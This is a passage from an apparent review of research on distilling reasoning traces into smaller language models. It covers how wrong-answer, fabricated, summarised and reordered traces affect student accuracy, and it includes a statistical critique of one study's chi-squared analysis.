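Almost everything cancels, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. In one failed attempt, the teacher correctly rewrites each fraction as (k + 1)/k but lets k run from 2 to 502 instead of from 1 to 501. It then cancels neighbouring terms and gets 503/2. Apart from that one slip, the trace is a good demonstration of how to solve this kind of problem. Misra and colleagues also found that early errors usually carry through to the end, so later numbers can be wrong even when the method is right.

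Simple probability suggests that many failed attempts look like this. Suppose a trace has n steps, each goes wrong independently with probability p, and any mistake spoils the answer. Then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a trace has 20 steps, each with an independent 4% chance of a mistake, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The answer would then be right 44% of the time, close to the 46% that Yu and colleagues' teacher achieved. The failed traces would contain 1.4 mistakes on average, so about 93% of their steps would be sound. Real mistakes aren't independent, and some attempts take a hopeless approach from the first line, but the example shows how a teacher can get about half its answers wrong and still write mostly good reasoning.

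In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this on failed attempts at problems from the same collection. They had two language models grade the intermediate steps in samples of 10,000 traces. The first judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the second in 82%. The researchers checked 200 grades from each model by hand and disagreed with 3 of the first model's and 15 of the second's.

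A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives two attempts at the same counting problem. A student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are nine ways to do this: three with both mathematics courses, three with only algebra and three with only geometry. One attempt uses this method but counts six ways instead of three in each of the last two cases, and answers 15. The other counts the three combinations with both mathematics courses three times, forgets the remaining cases, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by luck. A filter that checks only final answers keeps the second trace and discards the first.

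Chandra and colleagues read twenty traces from Google's Gemma-2-27B, ten with right answers and ten with wrong ones. In each group, four traces were wrong throughout. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the reasoning in "correct" and "incorrect" training sets can differ much less than the labels imply.

### Students trained only on failed attempts

Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 competition problems. A program checked the final answers and sorted the traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers then trained separate copies of each student on the two sets. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

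| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

These students trained with the standard loss. The overall figure of 94.7% also covers runs with a different loss, which puts less weight on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. With that loss, all four students kept between 94% and 99% of the gain. Llama's larger drop in the table therefore may not mean much, although Llama is the only student from outside the teacher's model family.

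The incorrect set has 16% more traces than the correct set. It also leans towards harder problems, because problems the teacher always solves appear only in the correct set and problems it never solves appear only in the incorrect set. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the mistakes. There is no answer-only baseline, but training on wrong answers could hardly have taught the students to give right ones, so the gain must come from the traces or from learning the response format.

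The two kinds of trace also had similar effects outside mathematics. On tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, the averages differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points with the standard loss, and two of the four students scored higher after training on wrong-answer traces. Changing the teacher made little difference to the gap. With traces from Google's Gemma3-12B, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% in mathematics after training on correct traces and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. With traces from Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, which average about 9,000 tokens instead of 1,300, it scored 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with incorrect ones.

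### Ways of working or facts

Yu and colleagues explain these results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. They propose that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts, linking one step to the next and keeping up a long derivation, and that the particular facts and numbers in the traces matter less.

They first tested whether students memorise the mistakes by giving Qwen3-4B-Base the same 3,000 problems it had trained on. Its accuracy was 13.1% before training, 34.6% after training on wrong answers to these problems, and 36.4% after training on right ones. Memorising the wrong answers should have lowered the score, so the student trained on them can't have memorised many. But the student trained on correct traces can't have memorised many answers either, because it had seen the right answer to at least 46% of the problems and still solved only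 36.4%. The test therefore shows that students memorise few answers of any kind with this amount of training, not that they reject wrong ones in particular.

Next, the researchers trained each student only on problems it could already solve. They gave each student eight attempts at every problem in the full collection and kept the problems it got right at least seven times, which left 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many teacher traces for these few problems improved benchmark scores about as much as training on the same number of traces for 3,000 random problems. The students can't have gained from learning new answers, although they may still have learned new methods from the teacher's traces. In a related test, correct traces drawn from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems worked about as well as those drawn from 4 attempts at each of 16,000.

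A third experiment added wrong-answer traces to a small set of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% when the researchers added five wrong-answer traces for each correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Each run made 15 passes through its data, so adding the wrong-answer traces also meant six times as many training steps. Some of the improvement may come from this longer training.

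The student's results over repeated attempts also fit the behavioural hypothesis. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 50.5% of the benchmark problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 6.9% of its attempts succeeded. Training on correct traces raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57.5%, and training on incorrect traces raised it to 56.1%. Both nearly quadrupled the success rate per attempt. The students mostly became more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, which is consistent with the broader idea that fine-tuning draws out existing ability.

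### The cost of discarding failures

If the reasoning in failed attempts is mostly sound, filtering them out wastes useful training data. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared training on equal numbers of Qwen3-8B traces with correct and incorrect final answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% with either kind. The 14-billion-parameter version did better with correct traces (68.2% against 63.8%), and the 32-billion version did better with incorrect ones (74.1% against 72.0%).

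On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B surprisingly scored higher after training on wrong-answer traces (66.2%) than after training on correct ones (51.4%). Tian and colleagues suggest that failed attempts are more varied, which keeps the student from fitting too closely to a few solution patterns. But scores on these tests also depend on whether the scoring program can read the format of a model's answer. The untrained Llama model scored 0.47% on one of the tests, MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. Some of the gap between the two kinds of trace could therefore come from answer format.

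Hou and colleagues also found that general reasoning improved when they added about 98,000 wrong-answer traces to 39,000 correct ones. Replacing roughly 10,000 of the wrong-answer traces with new correct ones didn't raise the average score, which went from 43.7% to 43.4%. That suggests the wrong-answer traces were about as useful as extra correct ones, but the swap replaced only about a tenth of them.

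*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage from keeping traces with wrong answers, but its comparison is harder to interpret. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another school competition. Training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The filtered set is less than half the size and lacks many of the long traces for hard problems. Fan and colleagues didn't train on a random 421 of the 1,000, which would have separated the effect of size from that of correctness. The differences are also only two and six questions, because each test has 30. On AIME, both trained models scored below the original model's 73.3%, partly because the method aims to shorten traces.

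### A model's mistakes against correct human solutions

Chandra and colleagues compared failed attempts with correct solutions written by people. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. If a problem had both right and wrong answers, the researchers picked one solution of each kind. The table gives the best score each student reached during training.

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Model, wrong answers | Model, right answers |
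|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP (programming) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |

The two-point lead on MATH500 is only ten problems, but the leads on the other tests are large. However, human solutions were a weak baseline. Without any training, Llama scored 39% on GSM8K and Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH500 when their prompts included four worked examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little on MATH500 and GSM8K from any of the training sets, probably because it was already good at such problems.

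Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that wrong-answer traces contain many valid steps. The other is that text written by a similar model is closer to what the student would write itself, so the student learns from it more easily. They measured closeness partly with perplexity, the exponential of the standard training loss averaged over tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

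To test the second explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Perplexity fell from 3.996 to 3.873. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH500 from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrases also worked better than Gemma-2-27B's own solutions, which gave 34% when their final answers were right and 32% when they were wrong.

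Wording clearly matters, but a 3% fall in perplexity is small for an effect this large, so the paraphrases may have helped in other ways. In the printed example, the paraphrase ends with the answer line that the prompt requires, and the human original doesn't. Closeness can't be the only factor either. Gemma-2-2B's own traces should be the closest of all, yet its best score after training on its own wrong-answer traces was 15%, compared with 19% for those of the larger Gemma-2-27B, even though more of its own were available. However, Fan and colleagues found that a student learned more from its own traces than from the same number by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from another family.

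Training on wrong-answer traces did more harm on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A failed attempt might contain correct subtractions but end at 31, so it gives no example of a successful search. Gemma-2-2B reached 16% with wrong-answer traces and 36% with correct ones. It scored 6% with four worked examples and no training, so the wrong-answer traces produced only a third of the gain from correct ones.

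### Errors written on purpose

Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were wrong from beginning to end. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The fabricated solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, multiplies by 4, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26. The researchers mixed such traces with correct ones from the same model and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

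| Training traces | Best score on MATH500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | not applicable |
| Human, correct | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model, natural wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| A quarter fabricated | 18% | 0.55 |
| Half fabricated | 14% | 0.59 |
| Three quarters fabricated | 12% | 0.58 |
| All fabricated | 8% | 0.59 |

Natural failures and fabricated solutions all end in a wrong answer, but their effects are very different. Measured from the untrained student's 12%, natural failures kept 64% of the gain from correct traces. Fabricated solutions left the student worse than no training, at −36% of that gain. The model-written sets all have almost the same starting loss, so they are about equally close to the student's own writing, but they differ in how much valid reasoning they contain.

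Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, also found damage from deliberate errors. Cho collected about 20,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice ones about science, common sense and reasoning. For each, ChatGPT wrote either a true explanation of the right answer or a false explanation of a randomly chosen wrong one. Cho then fine-tuned two of Meta's older models on sets with different shares of false examples. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2:

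| False examples | Average on all benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model can score consistently below that only if it has some information about the right answer and avoids that answer. When asked whom to visit when sick, the fully corrupted model chose an engineer and then praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Retraining on correct data restored most, but not all, of the lost performance.

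The sharp drop at the end of the table makes sense if the model learns how often each option is given as the answer. If a share c of the training examples have false answers, the right option in a four-option question appears with probability 1 − c and each wrong one with probability c/3. When c is 75%, all four are equally common, so the model can't learn from their frequencies which is right. Above 75%, the right option is the least common, so the model can learn to avoid it. It can't learn such a rule from failed attempts at open-ended mathematics problems, because wrong answers can be almost any number.

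Cho's experiment differs from Yu and colleagues' in other ways too. ChatGPT wrote each false explanation to support a wrong answer, whereas Yu and colleagues' teacher was trying to solve the problem. In Cho's sample replies, the answer comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't help the model work it out. Cho tested the models without asking them to reason first, and notes that asking them to might change the results. Even correct training data raised the average by less than a point, so models trained on false data had almost no gain to retain but could still lose much of what they already knew.

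The last point may also apply to *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. GPT-4o was already nearly perfect on the tests before fine-tuning, so correct examples could do little to improve it.

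## Question answering with deliberately wrong steps

Cho's false explanations came with false answers, so that experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept every answer correct but made every step of the trace wrong. On one of their three sets of questions, two small models answered more questions correctly after training on these incorrect traces than after training on correct ones. However, training on answers alone worked about as well as training on either kind of trace on most of the tests, so the models may not have needed traces.

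The paper appeared in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. It includes a separate study of how readable people find different kinds of traces.

### Two steps that a rule can check

In open-book question answering, the model receives a question and a text, and must find the answer in the text. Bhambri and colleagues split this task into a classification step, which names the type of question, and a retrieval step, which quotes the fact or passage that answers the question.

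Bhambri and colleagues used a rule to build each correct trace by putting the right type and the right fact into a fixed sentence, and each incorrect trace by putting in a wrong type and a wrong fact. A program can then check both steps in a trained student model's traces. They preferred this to using another language model as a judge, because the judge's mistakes would have made it unclear what the students were learning from.

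One question comes from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that happen at the same time. The text gives ten facts about a person called Morus Hasratyan, including these four:

- worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966
- worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975
- worked for Bishop's University from 1972 to 1975
- worked for Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959

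The question is who else employed Hasratyan while he or she was at Haigazian University. The answer is the museum, and the type is "during", one of four possible relations in time.

| Source of the output | Type in the trace | Fact in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace written by the rule | during | museum, 1964 to 1975 | museum |
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | no trace | no trace | Bishop's University |
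| Llama-3.2-1B, answer-only training | no trace | no trace | museum |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on incorrect traces | overlap | Cranwell, February 1959 | museum |

In the last row, both steps are wrong and the answer is right. But the same model also got the answer right after training without traces.

### Accuracy on three datasets

Bhambri and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a form of LoRA and three passes through the data. Besides CoTemp, they used MARCO and bAbI. MARCO pairs real Bing queries with passages from web pages, and bAbI contains simple reading exercises from Facebook that test skills such as counting and deduction. The test sets for CoTemp, MARCO and bAbI have 950, 1,000 and 376 questions, respectively.

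| Dataset | Model | Answer only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp, incorrect traces beat correct ones by 11 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama, gaps too large to come only from the choice of test questions. Incorrect traces beat answer-only training by only 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, and with 950 questions a gap of up to about four points could easily be chance. The evidence that correct traces did worse than no traces is therefore stronger than the evidence that incorrect traces helped.

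On MARCO, training on correct traces did best, by 6 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama. With answer-only training, Qwen scored 3.4% and Llama 33.4% on the same questions. Qwen's low score may mean that it failed to learn the expected form of the answers, rather than that it needed a trace. On bAbI, answer-only training did best for both models, and Llama scored 10 points lower with incorrect traces.

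The share of the gain from correct traces that incorrect traces preserve is not very informative here. Untrained Qwen scored 6.4% on CoTemp and zero on the other two datasets, and untrained Llama scored 1.7% on MARCO and 12.8% on bAbI. Such low scores on easy reading exercises suggest that the untrained models often gave answers in the wrong format, which any of the three kinds of training would correct. For Qwen on CoTemp, training on incorrect traces produced 124% of the gain from correct ones, but answer-only training produced 116% of it.

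Whether a small model benefits from reasoning traces depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to analyse arguments. The model detected claims with 93.5% accuracy when trained with traces and 48.3% without them. It was slightly better at detecting evidence without traces (97.5% against 95.0%), and it scored 19.5% at detecting an argument's stance either way. On tasks where traces don't help, a model trained on incorrect traces can do well, but that result isn't evidence of how models use reasoning when they need it.

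### The right passage in a supposedly wrong trace

The next table shows how often the trained models got each step right on MARCO and bAbI.

| Dataset and model | Correct traces: type right | Correct traces: fact right | Incorrect traces: type right | Incorrect traces: fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.4% | 40.6% | 6.9% | 52.5% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 59.9% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
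| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 24.7% | 17.8% | 0% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 61.7% | 24.7% | 3.5% | 0% |

On MARCO, the models trained to cite wrong passages cited the right one about half the time, more often than the models trained to cite right ones. This is strange because, if every training trace named a wrong passage, a model that had learned the pattern should name the right one less often than chance. Qwen did learn to name the wrong question type. It named the right type only 6.9% of the time, while guessing among MARCO's five equally common types would be right 20% of the time.

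Several things could explain the high retrieval scores. The passages for a query all come from web pages about the same subject, so a passage the rule treats as wrong may repeat much of the right one. The traces from these models were also longer, by 25% for Qwen and 44% for Llama, so they may have quoted more text and had more chances to include the right passage. Or the rule may have let some right passages into the incorrect training set.

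Many of these traces contained the passage that holds the answer, so the MARCO scores don't measure how well a model answers after a useless trace. They are closer to Li and colleagues' results with partly random digits, where much of the useful content survived.

The bAbI traces are a cleaner test because the models trained on incorrect traces never retrieved the right facts. Qwen still answered 95.2% of the test set correctly and Llama 86.2%, always after a trace that failed the check. But both models could answer these questions almost perfectly with no trace.

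### Right answers after incorrect traces

Models trained on correct traces also gave many right answers after incorrect traces. For Llama, this happened on 25.7% of all CoTemp questions, 32.7% of MARCO questions and 71.5% of bAbI questions.

Some of these mistakes are harmless, because a trace counts as correct only if both steps are right. After training on correct traces, Qwen named the relation in the Hasratyan question as "equal" instead of "during", but it cited the museum job. The program marks that trace as incorrect, although a model could copy the right answer from it. On bAbI, a question typically needs about three facts, so a trace might miss one and still include the fact that matters most.

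Mistakes in the type can't account for all the correct answers that followed wrong steps, though. Llama retrieved the right facts on only 24.7% of bAbI questions but answered 94.4% correctly, so it answered at least 69.7% of the questions correctly without retrieving the right facts.

Comparing accuracy after correct and incorrect traces shows whether a correct trace makes a right answer more likely. The 2025 preprint gives enough percentages to reconstruct the counts for this comparison for models trained on correct traces. The last column is the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if trace correctness and answer correctness were independent.

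| Dataset and model | Right answers after a correct trace | Right answers after an incorrect trace | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 57% | 50% | 4.5 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 41% | 4.2 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 7% | 37% | 111 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 40% | 86 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 97% | 0.4 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 94% | 0.0 |

Some of the reported accuracies don't match the counts, which imply that Llama's accuracy on CoTemp was 44.0%, not 39.6%, and Qwen's on bAbI was 96.5%, not 94.4%. Qwen and Llama also have identical bAbI scores for both steps and the final answer, so one row of the results may be a copying error.

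In the CoTemp rows, Qwen's answer was wrong 43% of the time even when it had written the right type and the right fact and only had to copy a name from that fact. This is more surprising than the small gap between the columns, and it is better evidence of a disconnect between trace and answer than correct answers after incorrect traces, because a model can also get those answers directly from the text.

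The most prominent claim by Bhambri and colleagues is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. This figure is probably the share of all problems on which both the trace and the answer were correct. Their project page words it as "only 28% of the time", which suggests instead that a correct trace is usually followed by a wrong answer. In the reconstructed counts for Qwen on CoTemp, the trace and the answer were both correct on 27.5% of problems, and 57% of correct traces were followed by a correct answer.

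### What the chi-squared test can establish

Bhambri and colleagues used the chi-squared test to ask whether trace correctness and answer correctness are statistically independent, meaning that a right answer is equally likely after a correct trace and an incorrect one. The test compares the observed count in each cell of a table with the count to expect under independence:

$$E = \frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{N}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

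Here O is the observed count, E is the expected count and N is the number of questions. These are the reconstructed counts for Llama on CoTemp, with expected counts in brackets:

| Trace | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 174 (158.8) | 187 (202.2) | 361 |
| Incorrect | 244 (259.2) | 345 (329.8) | 589 |

Each cell differs from its expected count by about 15, which gives a chi-squared value of 4.17. If traces and answers were independent, a table of this size would give a value above 3.841 only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally reject independence above that threshold.

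Bhambri and colleagues report chi-squared values of 0.34 and 2.93, both below the threshold, and conclude that the tests "confirm the null hypothesis" of independence. A chi-squared test can't confirm a null hypothesis, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the common misreadings of such tests. A value below the threshold means only that the data would not be unusual if the hypothesis were true, and the same data may fit many other hypotheses equally well. The value of 2.93 isn't especially close to what independence predicts, since independent traces and answers would produce one at least that large only about 9% of the time.

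*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a nonsignificant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too insensitive to detect it. With 361 correct and 589 incorrect traces, the test rejects independence only if accuracy after the two kinds differs by at least about 6.5 points, and it would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The problem is worse on bAbI, where Llama gave only 21 wrong answers. Five of them followed correct traces, so one or two more or fewer would noticeably change the comparison.

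The reconstructed counts don't support independence across the three datasets either. Both CoTemp values are slightly above the threshold, and the MARCO values are far above it. The published tests may use revised counts, which would explain why no value in the table matches 0.34 or 2.93, but no small revision could make the MARCO results look independent.

On MARCO, right answers were much less common after correct traces. The type of question could affect both whether a model finds the right passage and whether it answers correctly, so this result doesn't show that finding the right passage made the models answer badly. When a query asks for a description, for instance, the right passage may be easy to recognise, but the expected answer is a long sentence that a small model rarely reproduces. When a query asks about a person or place, the passage may be harder to pick out, but the answer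 is only a name. Mixing these types in one table could produce a strong association even if the trace had no influence on the answer, and mixing other types could hide an influence.

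## Raw traces against readable ones as teaching material

The short correct traces in the question-answering experiments were very easy to read, but training on them usually worked no better than training without traces. Bhambri and colleagues therefore also trained student models on the much longer traces of DeepSeek-R1, and asked people how well they could follow each kind. The long traces gave the best results in three of the four students, but people rated them the hardest to follow.

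In most later studies, models learned more from raw traces than from shortened or tidied versions, though some rewritten traces worked better than the originals. A trace can be tiring to read because it contains a lot of reasoning, so a low readability rating doesn't mean the trace is meaningless.

### Four versions of the same reasoning

Bhambri and colleagues used four types of trace for CoTemp, the questions about events that happen at the same time. The first type was R1's own traces for questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the second and third by turning each R1 trace into a summary of under 100 words and, separately, into an explanation written after the fact. The fourth was the two-sentence correct trace built by a rule.

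One question is which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. In its trace, R1 checks the dates of his other posts and finds that two overlap. It questions whether party membership counts as a position, dismisses an entry about an Anglican bishop as a likely data error, and concludes that he was general secretary of his party. The summary keeps the dates and the conclusion. The rule-made trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the right fact but doesn't compare any dates.

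The students were two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Raw traces gave the highest accuracy in all of them except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-made traces did worst. Beating the rule-made traces was not hard, because they scored below answer-only training in all three models for which the paper reports both (the smallest gap was 82.0% against 82.9%, for Llama-3.1-8B). A likely reason is that rule-made traces leave out the hard part, so the student has to name the relation and pick the fact before writing down any comparison of dates.

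The ratings came from 100 people recruited through the website Prolific, in four groups of 25. All groups had the same five questions, but each saw only one type of trace and rated statements about it from 1 to 5.

| | Raw R1 | Summary | Explanation | Rule-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the Collard example | 320 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
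| Reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces averaged 3.40 over all six statements about interpretability and 4.59 over the three about mental load. The paper calls the table's figures medians, but medians of whole-number ratings wouldn't have decimals like these, so they are probably means.

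*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), an earlier stand-alone version, gives the test statistics. The Mann–Whitney test compares every rater in one group with every rater in the other, here 25 × 25 = 625 pairs, and counts the pairs in which one group's rating is higher. On understanding the model's conclusion, raw traces were rated higher than rule-made ones in 161 pairs, counting each tie as half, so rule-made traces were rated higher in about three pairs out of four.

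That is a clear difference, but 3.4 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people leaned towards agreeing that they could follow the raw traces. The study also measured only how well people felt they understood, not whether they did. One of the five explanations shown to raters contains a mistake. It argues that a Canadian politician couldn't have been Speaker of the Senate while he sat in the House of Commons, and drops a position that R1's raw trace had included and that belongs in the correct answer. Raters still gave the explanations 4.29 for fitting the facts, well above the raw traces.

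The stand-alone version concludes that the most useful training traces "need not have semantic structure". The ratings don't support this. R1's trace about Collard is long and hesitant, but nearly every sentence is relevant to the question. The comparison also changes several things at once. The raw traces are longer, contain more of the working, sound different and come from a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini.

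### What shortening removes

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested shortened traces on a larger scale. Two large teacher models, one from Alibaba and one from OpenAI, each wrote about 283,000 traces with correct answers, mostly to medical and mathematics questions. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-14B, then shortened every trace to between 9% and 21% of its original length, following instructions to keep the essential steps. Raw traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method.

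These are the scores for three students trained with LoRA on traces from the Alibaba teacher:

| Student | Raw | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Raw, cut to Ministral's length | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 41.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% |

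Griot and colleagues emphasise that training on shortened traces keeps up to 96% of the accuracy achieved with raw ones. But for Qwen3.5-9B, training on answers alone already reaches 91% of that accuracy. Llama's shortened traces kept 84%, 45% and 60% of the gain over answer-only training that raw traces gave the three student models.

In return, students trained on shortened traces generate far fewer tokens. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1,827 tokens per question after training on raw traces, and 223 or 168 after training on shortened ones. Shortening also cut the training data from 635 million tokens to about 102 or 74 million.

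To test whether length alone explains the scores, Griot and colleagues cut each raw trace off at the length of Ministral's version and kept the correct answer (fifth column). Llama-3.1-8B scored 20 points lower with these shortened traces than with Ministral's rewrites, and lower than with no trace. Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher with them than with Ministral's versions. So how much a student learns from traces of the same length can vary widely, depending on their content and on the student.

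In mathematics, training on shortened traces sometimes worked better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8% with raw traces and 58.1% with traces shortened by Llama-70B. After training on raw traces, it reached the students' 8,192-token limit on 15% of all questions, often during long calculations. The OpenAI teacher's traces are about half as long, and with them the same student scored higher on raw traces (69.0%) than on shortened ones (63.2%). The exception therefore seems to come from the token limit, not from an advantage of concise reasoning.

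Poor rewriting could also explain why students learn less from shortened traces. To check this, the researchers had another language model compare every shortened trace from the Alibaba teacher with its original, and it rated 98% of them faithful. But its instructions allowed a faithful version to omit false starts and redundant exploration, so the check shows that the rewriting models added few errors but doesn't show that they kept everything useful. Li, Cao and colleagues had argued that students need to see dead ends and recoveries. Losing facts may matter too, because raw traces had their largest advantage in medicine, where most of the text is specific details.

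The information also has to be in the text the student sees. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* reports that a student completed 24.4% of website tasks when its teacher had a high thinking budget and 41.5% when the teacher had a reduced one. The extra thinking didn't make the teacher's visible traces longer, so the student couldn't learn from it.

### The same information in a different order

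*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* comes closer to holding information constant. Its defence against unwanted distillation, called PART, puts each conclusion before its reasoning and removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". In one example, the original trace starts with "Okay, let's see" and gradually works out the goal of a problem about three people with radios. The rewritten trace starts with the goal, which is to check whether all three can communicate.

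The rewritten traces keep most of the original wording. A program found close matches in them for 91% of the pieces of the original traces, compared with 18% for summaries. Another 31 people compared pairs of traces, and most judged the rewritten ones about as informative as the originals. They clearly preferred the rewritten traces to summaries.

Students still learned less from them. For five students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average score across mathematics, programming and science tests fell by 6 to 11 points. On AIME 2024, the largest student scored 46.9% instead of 54.2%, and a 14-billion-parameter student scored 25.8% instead of 43.8%.

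Reordering should hurt students for the same reason as shuffled steps do, but the argument for removing self-talk is less obvious. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the student's probabilities for each possible next token, and $p_y$ is its probability for the token that actually comes next, the strength of the training signal at the network's output is the square root of

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

Suppose the student gives "Hmm" a probability of 5% and "The" 95%. The squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is 1.805 if the next token is "Hmm" and 0.005 if it is "The", so the gradient is 19 times as large for the less likely token. Students continue to give self-talk low probability throughout training, so removing it changes much of the training signal.

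But a strong signal isn't necessarily useful, since it may only reflect how hard it is to predict where a teacher writes "Hmm". Removing such phrases made little clear difference in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the reordering did more harm, though the scores for PART combine both changes. The experiments also lack a control in which the same model paraphrases the traces without reordering them, so errors or awkward phrasing from the rewriting could have contributed.

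Rewriting can do much more harm when it is designed only to disrupt training. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the teacher rewrites its own traces under an instruction optimised for that purpose. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 74.9% after training on the clean traces, 13.6% on the rewritten ones and 6.1% on answers alone. The rewriting therefore removed about nine tenths of the gain from training on clean traces instead of answers alone.

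### Rewritten traces that teach better

Rewriting can also help. Chandra and colleagues found that students learned more from a model's paraphrases of human solutions than from the originals, and two later studies found that rewriting traces written by models improved results.

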